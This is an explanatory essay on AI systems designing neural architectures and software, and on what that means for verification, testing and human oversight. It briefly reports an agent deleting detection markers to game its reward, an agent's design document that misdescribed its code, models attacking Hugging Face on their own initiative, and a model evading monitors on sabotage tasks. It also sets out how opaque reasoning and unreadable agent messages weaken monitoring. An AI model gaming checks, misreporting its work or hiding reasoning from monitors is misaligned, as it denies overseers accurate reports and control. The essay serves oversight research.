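A more recent project produced a much simpler design. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes how 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra worked as a team to improve Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a newer human design in the same family. Each copy had a written profile in a different scientific field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The copies kept private notes and shared their results. In 80 rounds, the team trained and tested 63 designs. People fixed the depth and width of the network, and each training step had to take less than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

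The team's best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds one vector (a list of numbers) to GDN2's memory. GDN2 stores information in a matrix, and what it reads out depends on the query. The new vector contributes the same information to every query, like the constant c in the equation of a straight line, y = mx + c.

The two parts also learn in a fixed order, first the vector and then the matrix. Suppose that together they predict 4 when the right value is 10. If correcting the vector raises the prediction to 9, the matrix has to learn only the remaining 1. The contents of the matrix therefore depend on the vector, so an auditor has to study them together. An earlier version that corrected the matrix first was better at predicting text but worse at reasoning and retrieval.

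At 1.3 billion weights, with the same total computation for training, the new design did better than GDN2 on every type of test. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

| Test | GDN2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding planted facts in long texts | 66.9% | 67.3% |
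| Finding answers in real documents | 32.5% | 33.4% |

The gains are modest, but the vector adds hardly any computation. The strict time limit may be one reason this team didn't keep adding extra paths as ASI-Arch did.

The design also comes with more evidence about why each part is there than most human-designed architectures do. The shared record contains the reason for each proposal and the result of each test. A researcher with a background in linear attention proposed the vector, building on a human-written paper from the same year. A second researcher made the vector's reference point learnable, a third changed how strongly the memory corrects its errors, and a fourth settled the order of the corrections.

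### Dividing a network in order to search it

AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, is the clearest case of an AI that creates modules because its method requires them. A language model first designs a complete network for a task. It then divides the network into up to 20 named slots and writes up to eight interchangeable versions of the part in each. A conventional search program then tries different combinations of these versions.

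Twenty slots with eight options each allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, far too many to test. An early trial that gave every operation its own slot allowed about 10⁹⁰. Some of the model's networks were also just long lists of basic operations, so Jeong and colleagues added an agent called the Modularizer, which groups the operations into self-contained blocks and checks that the network still produces the same output. Without it, the system sometimes cut the network into very small pieces, and the search became unstable.

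This supports the argument that capable machines still need modules when they search by trying combinations, though the benefit was limited. AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, but the language model's first design had already beaten them on 10. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks ten times each, the search through the slots brought a statistically significant improvement on three.

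The slots make parts easy to replace, but not necessarily easy to understand. In a task to predict the results of chess games, one of the starting networks was clearly modular, with a separate branch and gate for each type of piece. The search replaced those gates with a single one where the branches merge, so an auditor can no longer tell directly from the gates how much weight the network gives to rooks.

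### Agents and programs that AI rewrites

AI systems can also redesign the software around a model. In "Automated Design of Agentic Systems," a 2024 project by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, a language model wrote new agents as code, tested them, and drew ideas from an archive of earlier agents. One of the best agents generated several answers to a puzzle, criticized and revised them, and combined the most promising ones. People had already published versions of all these techniques.

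The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that modifies its own code. Changes such as better file-editing tools and a step that compares several attempts raised its score on a standard set of software repairs from 20% to 50%. The language model inside it stayed the same, so the agent modified only ordinary code that people can read.

AI systems can still tamper with readable code. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored well by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims.

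AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that helped design the Gemini probes, also evolved a program that Google uses to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. The AlphaEvolve team preferred this program to a neural network policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. They reported that the program performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. AI design could therefore make some systems easier to audit, by using code for tasks that developers would otherwise have left to trained weights.

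The code is not always simple, however. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies, which decide what to discard when a processor's small, fast memory fills up. Starting from Mockingjay, the best human policy, the search took 18 days to produce one that made a simulated processor 8.0% faster than a simple standard policy did, compared with 7.0% for Mockingjay.

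Gupta and colleagues tested the contributions of the new policy's four added mechanisms by switching them on one after another. Two accounted for most of the gain. The other two helped only in combination with all the others, so an auditor who tested either one alone might have decided that it did nothing. Thompson's evolved circuit posed a similar problem, but here people needed experiments to find out which parts mattered even though they had every line of code.

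Some of ArchAgent's other policies were hard to understand, with thousands of changed lines, because the language models occasionally did not follow requests for simplicity. Limiting the amount of code made the results much easier to explain, but Gupta and colleagues expect manual checking to remain a bottleneck. One policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% only because a flaw in the simulator made data that bypassed the cache disappear.

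Optimization sometimes made the code simpler. For programs that run on Google's servers, the search removed all of Mockingjay's key components and produced a simpler policy that was 8.2% faster than the standard one. Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than the standard policy. It suited a different kind of workload, so much of its complexity didn't help here.

### How much do the designs owe to people?

Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each idea in ASI-Arch's designs.

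| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The 105 selected designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers given to the system | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The system's own invention | 10.1% | 6.6% |

These figures are rough and probably understate the human contribution. The proposing model may have reproduced an "invention" from a paper that wasn't in the collection. The system's experiments also began with a human architecture, so the lessons from them are partly about human ideas. On the other hand, ASI-Arch gave the model notes on human papers in every round, which must have increased those papers' share.

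*ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hardware design, reports similar results. It examined 72 designs whose code was written by agents, including cache policies and circuits that predict which instruction a program will run next. A design counted as novel if it did more than combine up to three known methods and adjust their settings. Only one design qualified, according to the language model that labelled them. It discarded data from a cache almost at random, and it ran at 0.91 times the speed of the simple standard policy.

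Most human engineering would also fail this test of novelty, and the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5, is no longer the best available. A mismatch they observed between one submission's design document and its code may matter more to auditors. The agent's document described a predictor with a single table, but the code contained two tables and a third component that chose between them. Auditors therefore can't assume that a system works in the familiar way because its design document uses a familiar name.

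### Missing measurements

None of these projects appears to have measured the modularity of its designs or tested whether an outsider could audit them. ASI-Arch's judge rated the complexity and elegance of the code, but those ratings are opinions and don't measure how separable the parts are. ArchAgent's line counts measure length, not coupling. The evidence that these architectures are no harder to audit than human-designed ones is mostly that they resemble human designs.

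Tidy code doesn't guarantee separable weights either, but Xu and colleagues have released the code for all 105 designs, so other researchers could test the weights directly. They could train DeltaNet and the five finalists on the same data, disable each path in turn, and see whether doing so impairs only a few abilities or all of them. They could also compare how much of each network's behaviour the same interpretability tools explain.

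### Will the resemblance last?

AI designers may depend less on human ideas as they accumulate results of their own. ASI-Arch's own experiments supplied a larger share of the ideas in its selected designs than in the rest. Liu and colleagues found that human knowledge and experience mattered about equally. On their scale, where GDN2 scores 0, the full team's best design scored 1.04. The best score fell to 0.54 without the profiles in human scientific fields and to 0.56 without the researchers' private notes. These were single runs, so the small difference between the last two scores isn't meaningful.

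Go offers a precedent for AI doing without human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later abandoned some of them for new ones. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but each of ASI-Arch's experiments took hours, even with a tiny network. While experiments take this much time and computing power, a designer has good reason to start from what people already know. That reason will weaken if AI systems learn to predict the results without training each network, or if computing power becomes much cheaper.

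Some of the resemblance to human designs may last because the human ideas are good. After ArchAgent's search discarded Mockingjay, it arrived at a policy close to SHiP, an older human design. The language models could have read about SHiP, so this doesn't count as an independent rediscovery, but the search kept the idea because it scored well. Gates and convolutions may survive in AI-designed networks for the same reason.

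Other similarities exist only because people required them. ASI-Arch couldn't change the layer's inputs or outputs, and Liu and colleagues' team couldn't change the network around the layer. Tools that read the running total passed between layers should therefore still work on these designs, although tools that examine attention patterns would need adapting. If a developer let the AI redesign the whole network, even the tools that read the running total might not work.

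Small changes can also accumulate over generations. ASI-Arch did little to test this, because its search was broad rather than deep. About 78% of the selected designs it found after its first 900 experiments were direct modifications of designs from those first 900. Suppose a longer search keeps 95% of a design's parts in each generation. About 60% of the original parts would remain after ten generations and 8% after fifty. Someone who had followed every step might still understand the result. An outside auditor who knew only the human original would recognize very little of it and would have to rely on the AI designers' own records of what they changed and why.

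## Does checking a system require taking it apart?

Anyone who wants to prove something about a system, rather than just test it on examples, has a strong reason to divide it into components. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that the number of states a system can be in is the product of the numbers for its components. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states. A computer that checks a million states per second would check them all in under three hours, but it would need about three million years for twenty such components.

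If the verifier can examine each component separately, with a stated assumption about how its neighbours behave, ten components require roughly a hundred cases and twenty require two hundred. The verifier must also check that the neighbours behave as assumed. Simpler assumptions save more work. An assumption with three states of its own triples the work for that component, and one that describes the neighbours in full saves no work.

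### Assume-guarantee reasoning

*Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), a review, credits the computer scientist Amir Pnueli with this method, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives the rule for two components, M₁ and M₂. To prove that together they have some property P, the verifier finds an assumption A and checks two things:

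1. M₁ has property P when it runs alongside anything that satisfies A.
2. M₂ never does anything that A rules out.

For example, a pump fills a 10-litre tank at one litre per second until a sensor signals it to stop. The property to prove is that the tank never overflows, assuming the stop signal arrives within two seconds of the water reaching 7 litres.

The first check covers only the pump, which adds at most two litres after the 7-litre mark, so the water never rises above 9 litres. The second check covers only the sensor, which takes a reading every second and needs less than a second to send a signal, so the signal always arrives in time. The tank is therefore safe, and nobody had to examine the pump and sensor together. If an engineer later installs a pump that adds 1.5 litres per second, only the first check needs repeating.

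Now suppose that both programs run on one processor and the pump's program takes priority. While the pump is running, the stop signal takes four seconds instead of two, so the tank receives 11 litres and overflows. The rule is still valid, but the second check was of a sensor whose program had its own processor, and here it shares one. Repeating the two checks wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither description mentions the processor. Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit affected the output without being connected to it, and they would defeat the method in the same way.

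Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose two programs must each reply if the other sends a message first. They can both meet their specifications without ever sending anything. When verifiers want to prove that nothing bad ever happens, they can often justify circular assumptions by working forward one moment at a time. The same argument fails for proving that something good eventually happens.

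Good assumptions are also hard to write. Verifiers traditionally wrote them by hand, and the survey *Model Learning* (2019) describes the theoretical frameworks as less practical because of the human work they need. Learning algorithms can now propose assumptions automatically. They check whether M₁ would keep property P under a given sequence of events and, if so, add that sequence to what the assumption permits. The goal is the weakest assumption that works, because it restricts M₂ the least. For the original pump, the weakest assumption is that a stop signal arrives within three seconds, the time it takes to fill the tank. But according to *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* (2017), learning takes extra time, the assumptions can become very large, and verification may still fail.

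Dividing a system doesn't always make it easier to verify. In the 2000s, Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke took a set of example systems and tried every way of splitting each one in two. There were only a few cases where splitting let them verify a larger system than they could check whole, and those systems were only slightly larger. The method saves work when little passes between the parts, so it helps most with systems that are already modular.

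### Parts that pass alone and fail together

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each rule makes sense if the rival's price doesn't depend on the seller's own. Together, the rules raised both prices by about 27% per round, and the book's price passed $23 million before anyone intervened.

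Both rules fit on one line, and both programs did what their owners had asked. The fault came from the product of two numbers, and no one person had chosen both. So a system can behave in ways nobody wants even when every part is interpretable and aligned with its owner's wishes. The same applies to AI systems made of several models and tools. An auditor who completely understands one component knows how it responds to each input, but not which inputs the other components will send it.

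Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that audits of AI systems often miss this kind of problem. Auditors tend to examine either the model alone or the finished application from outside, and overlook the filters, databases, prompts and other services in between. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of these components a *cascade*.

In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies this as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. A passing remark about stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report, even though each step is reasonable given the output of the previous one.

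Neumann and Singh also explain that such a chain is hard to audit in parts because different companies run the components, and each can usually see only its own. Publishing a model's weights helps auditors examine the model but not the software around it. AI agents make the problem worse because they may choose their tools while they work. The chain then doesn't exist until someone makes a request, so nobody can check beforehand that its parts fit together. Neumann and Singh recommend examining components individually and in combination.

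### Proofs that nobody has to read

Machine-checked mathematics is the best evidence that a checker doesn't need to understand a system's structure. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program called the *kernel* to check each step. If the kernel accepts a proof, a reader who trusts the kernel has to understand what the theorem says but not why it is true.

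Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Two months later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, provides a map of the new proof.

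| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Size of the proof | 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas | 2.05 million declarations |
| What a reader has to check | A one-line statement | A statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions |

At 400 lines an hour, someone who knows group theory could read the 5,600 lines of definitions in 14 hours. Reading the whole classification proof would take more than 50 working years.

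The 5,600 figure comes from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). Buzzard explains that a reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem. One natural attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version would pass, but a different mistake could make the statement trivially true, and its proof would pass easily. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions behind the classification. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof works.

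The label "checked in Lean" can also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena Project reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. In *The Footprint Moved*, Artificial Wasteland re-examined 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

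Checking a proof also doesn't verify the explanation that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow with its English proof and found that the two don't correspond. The Lean theorem is still proved, but a reader of the English version may not learn why it holds. The agent-written hardware predictor whose design document didn't match its code posed a similar problem for auditors.

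### The structure that the proofs still need

A reader can ignore the structure of these proofs only because Lean itself is modular. The kernel is separate from the rest of the software, so a fault elsewhere shouldn't lead it to accept a false theorem, although a fault in the kernel itself can.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof assistant Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it too. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that a week-old version of nanoda had a separate bug, and argues that independent checking still works because the false proof needed both bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is more skeptical and knows of no case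 in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed.

Lean's developers responded with a kernel that has a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel as a source of false theorems, but the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program could still contain a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, therefore recommends also using a second version written in a different programming language. He adds that outside checkers don't yet scale to the largest proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

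Some faults outside the kernel are easy to spot if a reader knows where to look. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny false proof that exploited a bug in how Lean handles text. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and this theorem's list included an extra entry showing that the proof also relied on the compiler being correct. An auditor could find that entry without following any of the argument.

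The agents that wrote the proofs also needed structure. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded when they used the Prove2Me platform. Anthropic says it kept a graph of theorem statements and stored them in separate files from their proofs. An agent could then use a theorem without reading its proof, much as a programmer can use a module without reading its code. Axiom's system divided the classification into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

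Lean's check is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Each theorem's proof relies on the statements of other theorems, and the kernel checks that those theorems are also proved. Lean doesn't allow circular dependencies between theorems, and it can list every axiom a proof uses, so none can stay hidden. These proofs are therefore evidence that a *person* doesn't have to take a system apart to check it, provided that the system has precise internal boundaries and a program can check them all.

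### Are the proofs well organized?

The Fermat proof is organized well enough to use but is not easy to read. Buzzard compiled and checked it, and told Anthropic that such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) says the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main library, and that moving between files can be slow even on a very powerful computer. Anthropic says the code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib already has around 3,000 proposed changes waiting and that its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code.

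To look for cheating, Buzzard asked an agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100 among more than 13 million, which Buzzard inspected personally. They defined a harmless shortcut. This kind of audit works because Lean code has strict categories, so an auditor knows which lines the kernel has checked and which a person needs to inspect.

A later project is more clearly organized. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines as a reusable library, with tags that link each declaration to a reference work on algebraic geometry. The library follows the structure of that work, which people had spent two decades organizing, so it provides little evidence of how an AI would organize a new subject.

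In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole approach. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. They now argue that large numbers of unreadable machine proofs separate solving problems from understanding them and use up human readers' limited attention. Anthropic partly agrees and says that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can follow.

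But human readers miss errors too. While formalizing the classification, Axiom found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve, the most serious in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Experts had built on that work for decades. A machine check is more reliable than a readable proof for establishing whether a theorem is true, but people need the readable version to learn from the proof or to judge what would still hold if an assumption changed.

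### Why trained networks are harder to verify

A machine can check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians agree on what the theorem says. Most of what people want from an AI system has no agreed formal statement. To prove that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon, a developer would have to specify which texts count as help, but the same chemistry lesson might help one reader build a weapon and teach another to store chemicals safely.

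Researchers therefore verify narrower properties. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified some properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden neurons. One property was that when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, the network's score for the "clear of conflict" advice would not exceed a set limit. For image classifiers, a common specification is that no tiny change to the pixels may change the label. Researchers can check this without defining what a cat looks like, but a network that labels every cat as a dog could still meet the specification.

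Even a precisely stated property can take a lot of computation to prove. Consider a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two, so its output is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. If a verifier bounds each neuron separately, each can reach 1, so the verifier can only prove that the output is at most 2. The separate bounds leave out the fact that the two neurons are never active together.

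To get the right answer, the verifier can treat positive and negative inputs as separate cases. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could require about 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice, tools check far fewer by finding bounds that rule out many cases at once, and by considering only small changes to an input, which leave most neurons fixed.

The results were still limited in 2024, when Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported some of the best figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of images only 32 pixels wide. They trained networks to be easy to verify. They could guarantee a correct and stable label for about 63% of the test images when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and for about 35% at 8 steps. A broad guarantee about a language model with billions of weights is a far larger problem.

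AI systems that can write millions of lines of proof may help, but they can't supply a missing specification, and they can only succeed if a manageable proof exists. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed an argument that mathematicians had already divided into steps, whereas a trained network doesn't come with an argument for why it works.

In a 2024 paper, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues connected the length of such proofs to a model's structure. They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on their accuracy. For four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof has to run the model on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The researchers wrote much shorter proofs by using what they had learned about how the model worked. But small irregularities that their explanation left out added up and weakened the guarantees.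 If a less modular network has more such irregularities, it will be harder to verify, even if a very capable AI writes the proof.

### What testing from outside can establish

*Black-box testing* means giving a system inputs and judging its outputs without looking inside. If there are few enough possible inputs, it can check the system's behavior completely. The evolved retina networks had only 256 possible inputs, so researchers could test every one, however tangled the wiring was. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so testers can try only a tiny sample.

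A sample still supports a limited guarantee. If a system fails with probability p on each random input, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about three million tests without a failure. The result applies only to inputs like the ones tested. It gives little assurance if someone is deliberately searching for a failure, if a rare phrase triggers one, or if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

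A failed test proves that a fault exists, but may not reveal where it is. Neumann and Singh note that examining an application as a whole avoids tracing every link in the chain, but doesn't explain how an outcome came about. A test result also applies only to the version tested. After any change, a black-box tester has to start again, while someone who has verified separate modules can recheck only the one that changed and its interfaces.

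Dividing a system can also greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. Suppose an AI agent makes payments and a second AI system has to approve each one. A bad payment goes through only if the agent makes a mistake and the approver misses it. If the agent makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests, and the approver catches all of 3,000 planted mistakes, each probably fails less than once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, a bad payment should go through less than about once in a million times. Showing this takes 6,000 tests of the separate parts, instead of about three million tests of the whole system. But if both run on copies of the same model, the approver may miss exactly the mistakes that the agent makes. The tests then show only that a bad payment probably goes through less than once in 1,000 times.

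## What would human oversight lose?

People can oversee an AI system by reading what it writes while it works, as well as by testing it or proving things about it. Current models usually reason through a hard task in text before answering. They also keep notes and communicate with other agents in text. This text is an interface between one step of the work and the next, and people can read it without special tools. Developers use text mainly because models learn from it, not because it helps auditors, so an AI system that designed its successors purely for performance might replace it with something people can't read.

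In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. A policy expert says that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). OpenAI has said that its automated monitor, which reads such reasoning, would probably have caught the attack if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

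### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer produces each token by passing vectors through its layers in order. While it works on one token, it can look up vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but these only feed into higher layers. It can get a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing a token. If each layer can do one step of reasoning, a 60-layer model that needs 600 steps in a row has to write down some intermediate results and read them back. Researchers call this text the model's *chain of thought*.

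Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much a model can do without writing anything down. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation that never passes through text. For an ordinary transformer, it is roughly:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is the number of values in each vector, and context length is the number of tokens the model takes in. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context length of 262,144 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 5,220 basic operations. The same model could have a much greater depth if it worked differently:

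| How the model works | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Reasons in text, for any number of tokens | 5,220 |
| Also saves notes and messages other agents in text | 5,220 |
| Runs all its layers twice for each token | 10,440 |
| Passes a vector memory through five sessions, with one pass in each | 26,100 |
| Reasons for 1,000 steps in vectors | 5,220,000 |

By Redwood Research's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. An auditor can calculate the depth from the design before the model is trained. But the measure treats a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

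AI designers could increase this opaque depth without intending to. Kimi K3 uses Gated DeltaNet layers, from the same family that ASI-Arch and the team of sixteen AI researchers worked on. Redwood Research finds that these layers give Kimi K3 much more opaque depth per layer than standard transformers, and calls this somewhat concerning. ASI-Arch's score didn't include opaque depth, so the search didn't penalize it.

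### Why a designer might drop the text

Text carries much less information than the vectors inside a model. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 values, stored at 16 bits each, holds up to 131,072 bits, or about 7,700 times as much. A model probably couldn't use all that capacity, but feeding its vectors back in as input would let it keep several possibilities open instead of choosing one word.

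Text also has advantages for a designer. A model training on a written passage can process every position at once, because the words are already there. If each step needs a vector from the step before, the steps have to run one after another, which slows training. Text can also pass between different models, tools and people. So a search that optimizes only for performance might keep text for some purposes and drop it for others.

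### Released models that do more between words

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. An article by Sebastian Raschka describes two such models that anyone can download. Nanbeige4.2-3B uses its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B uses its 48 layers four times, as if it had 192. Both models still write in text, but they compute more between one token and the next.

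Estimates of how much looping saves vary widely. Kahn reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that compared models with about the same size, memory needs and computation per token, and estimated a saving of 7% to 18% in training. The second range is probably a better guide to what a large developer would gain. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

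Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used looping. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

Astra is harder to monitor, whatever its design. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. But OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol in the company's tests. Pachocki says that chains of thought are becoming harder to monitor for reasons that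 don't depend on architecture. One reason may be that better models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models with no chain of thought. Human overseers could therefore lose much of the information they get from text even if the architecture stays the same.

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested looping directly. They gave Ouro models questions along with a user's correct guess, and in some runs told the models to hide their reliance on it. A second model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it revealed that the guess had mattered. When the smaller Ouro model ran eight loops instead of its usual four, the monitoring score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6%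 on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks changed little. Looped models were also no harder to monitor overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although the models compared also differed in training. All these models were small, so the results are weak evidence about a looped model as capable as Astra.

DiffusionGemma, a model Google released in 2026, departs further from ordinary text reasoning. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing draft words and vectors from each round to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that, if nobody can read those vectors, the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model.

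Engels and colleagues then rebuilt each vector from only the eight most likely tokens at its position, and the model did just as well on standard tests. These tokens were mostly guesses at the final text. If this means the vectors count as readable, DiffusionGemma's depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The two models were also about equally easy to monitor. But DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards the directions that represent words, and the researchers warn that models designed or trained differently might be much more opaque. Later words in a block can also change earlier ones, so the finished text doesn't show the order in which the model worked things out.

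A vector interface may be readable, but someone has to work out how to read each new one. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested models that reason in vectors, using a tool that translates the vectors into text. On mathematics problems, monitors trained on these translations could tell whether a model had relied on a hint about as well as they could from ordinary written reasoning, but they still did worse on question answering. Davies and Bearman say that no leading model has been confirmed to reason in vectors in this way.

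### Memories and messages without words

Suppose a company's AI assistant learns that a customer called Acme usually pays late. If it saves this as a sentence, a manager can find, check and correct it. If it saves a vector, the manager can delete the file but can't tell what it contains. If the assistant learns by adjusting its weights, there is no file to delete, because the lesson is spread over a huge number of weights that also store everything else the model has learned.

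Weight changes also make earlier audits less useful, because the model that the auditors examined no longer exists. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much greater if changes are both unreadable and unlimited, so that a model can drift arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. It adds that people might learn to interpret some weight changes. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write that memory features are already widely used, while weight changes after release are still a research topic. They object that evaluators nevertheless treat AI systems as if they stayed frozen after release.

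Agents could also send each other vectors instead of sentences. Copies of one model might be able to use each other's vectors directly because they share the same internal formats. Investigators could still see what each agent did, but they couldn't read what the agents had planned together. An AI designer that controlled both the sending and receiving agents would have little reason to keep the messages readable to humans.

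### A forecast from the UK AI Security Institute

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Loss of Oversight*, a forecast of how oversight might weaken. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based it on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, along with published research and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and concluded that its current foundations will probably erode unless somebody intervenes.

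The report rates each of these for likelihood and severity, based on expert judgment rather than measured frequencies. Taylor explains in a post about the report that "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The top severity rating means that the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight with no clear fallback. The report's summary covers only the most likely and most severe problems, and it includes architectural changes to how systems remember and learn.

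The overall conclusion can be more certain than any single forecast. If twenty problems were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88%. But they aren't independent, because several depend on the same developments, such as more training or greater autonomy. That makes it less likely that at least one will occur, but more likely that several will occur together. Simultaneous problems matter because overseers rely on one method to catch what another misses.

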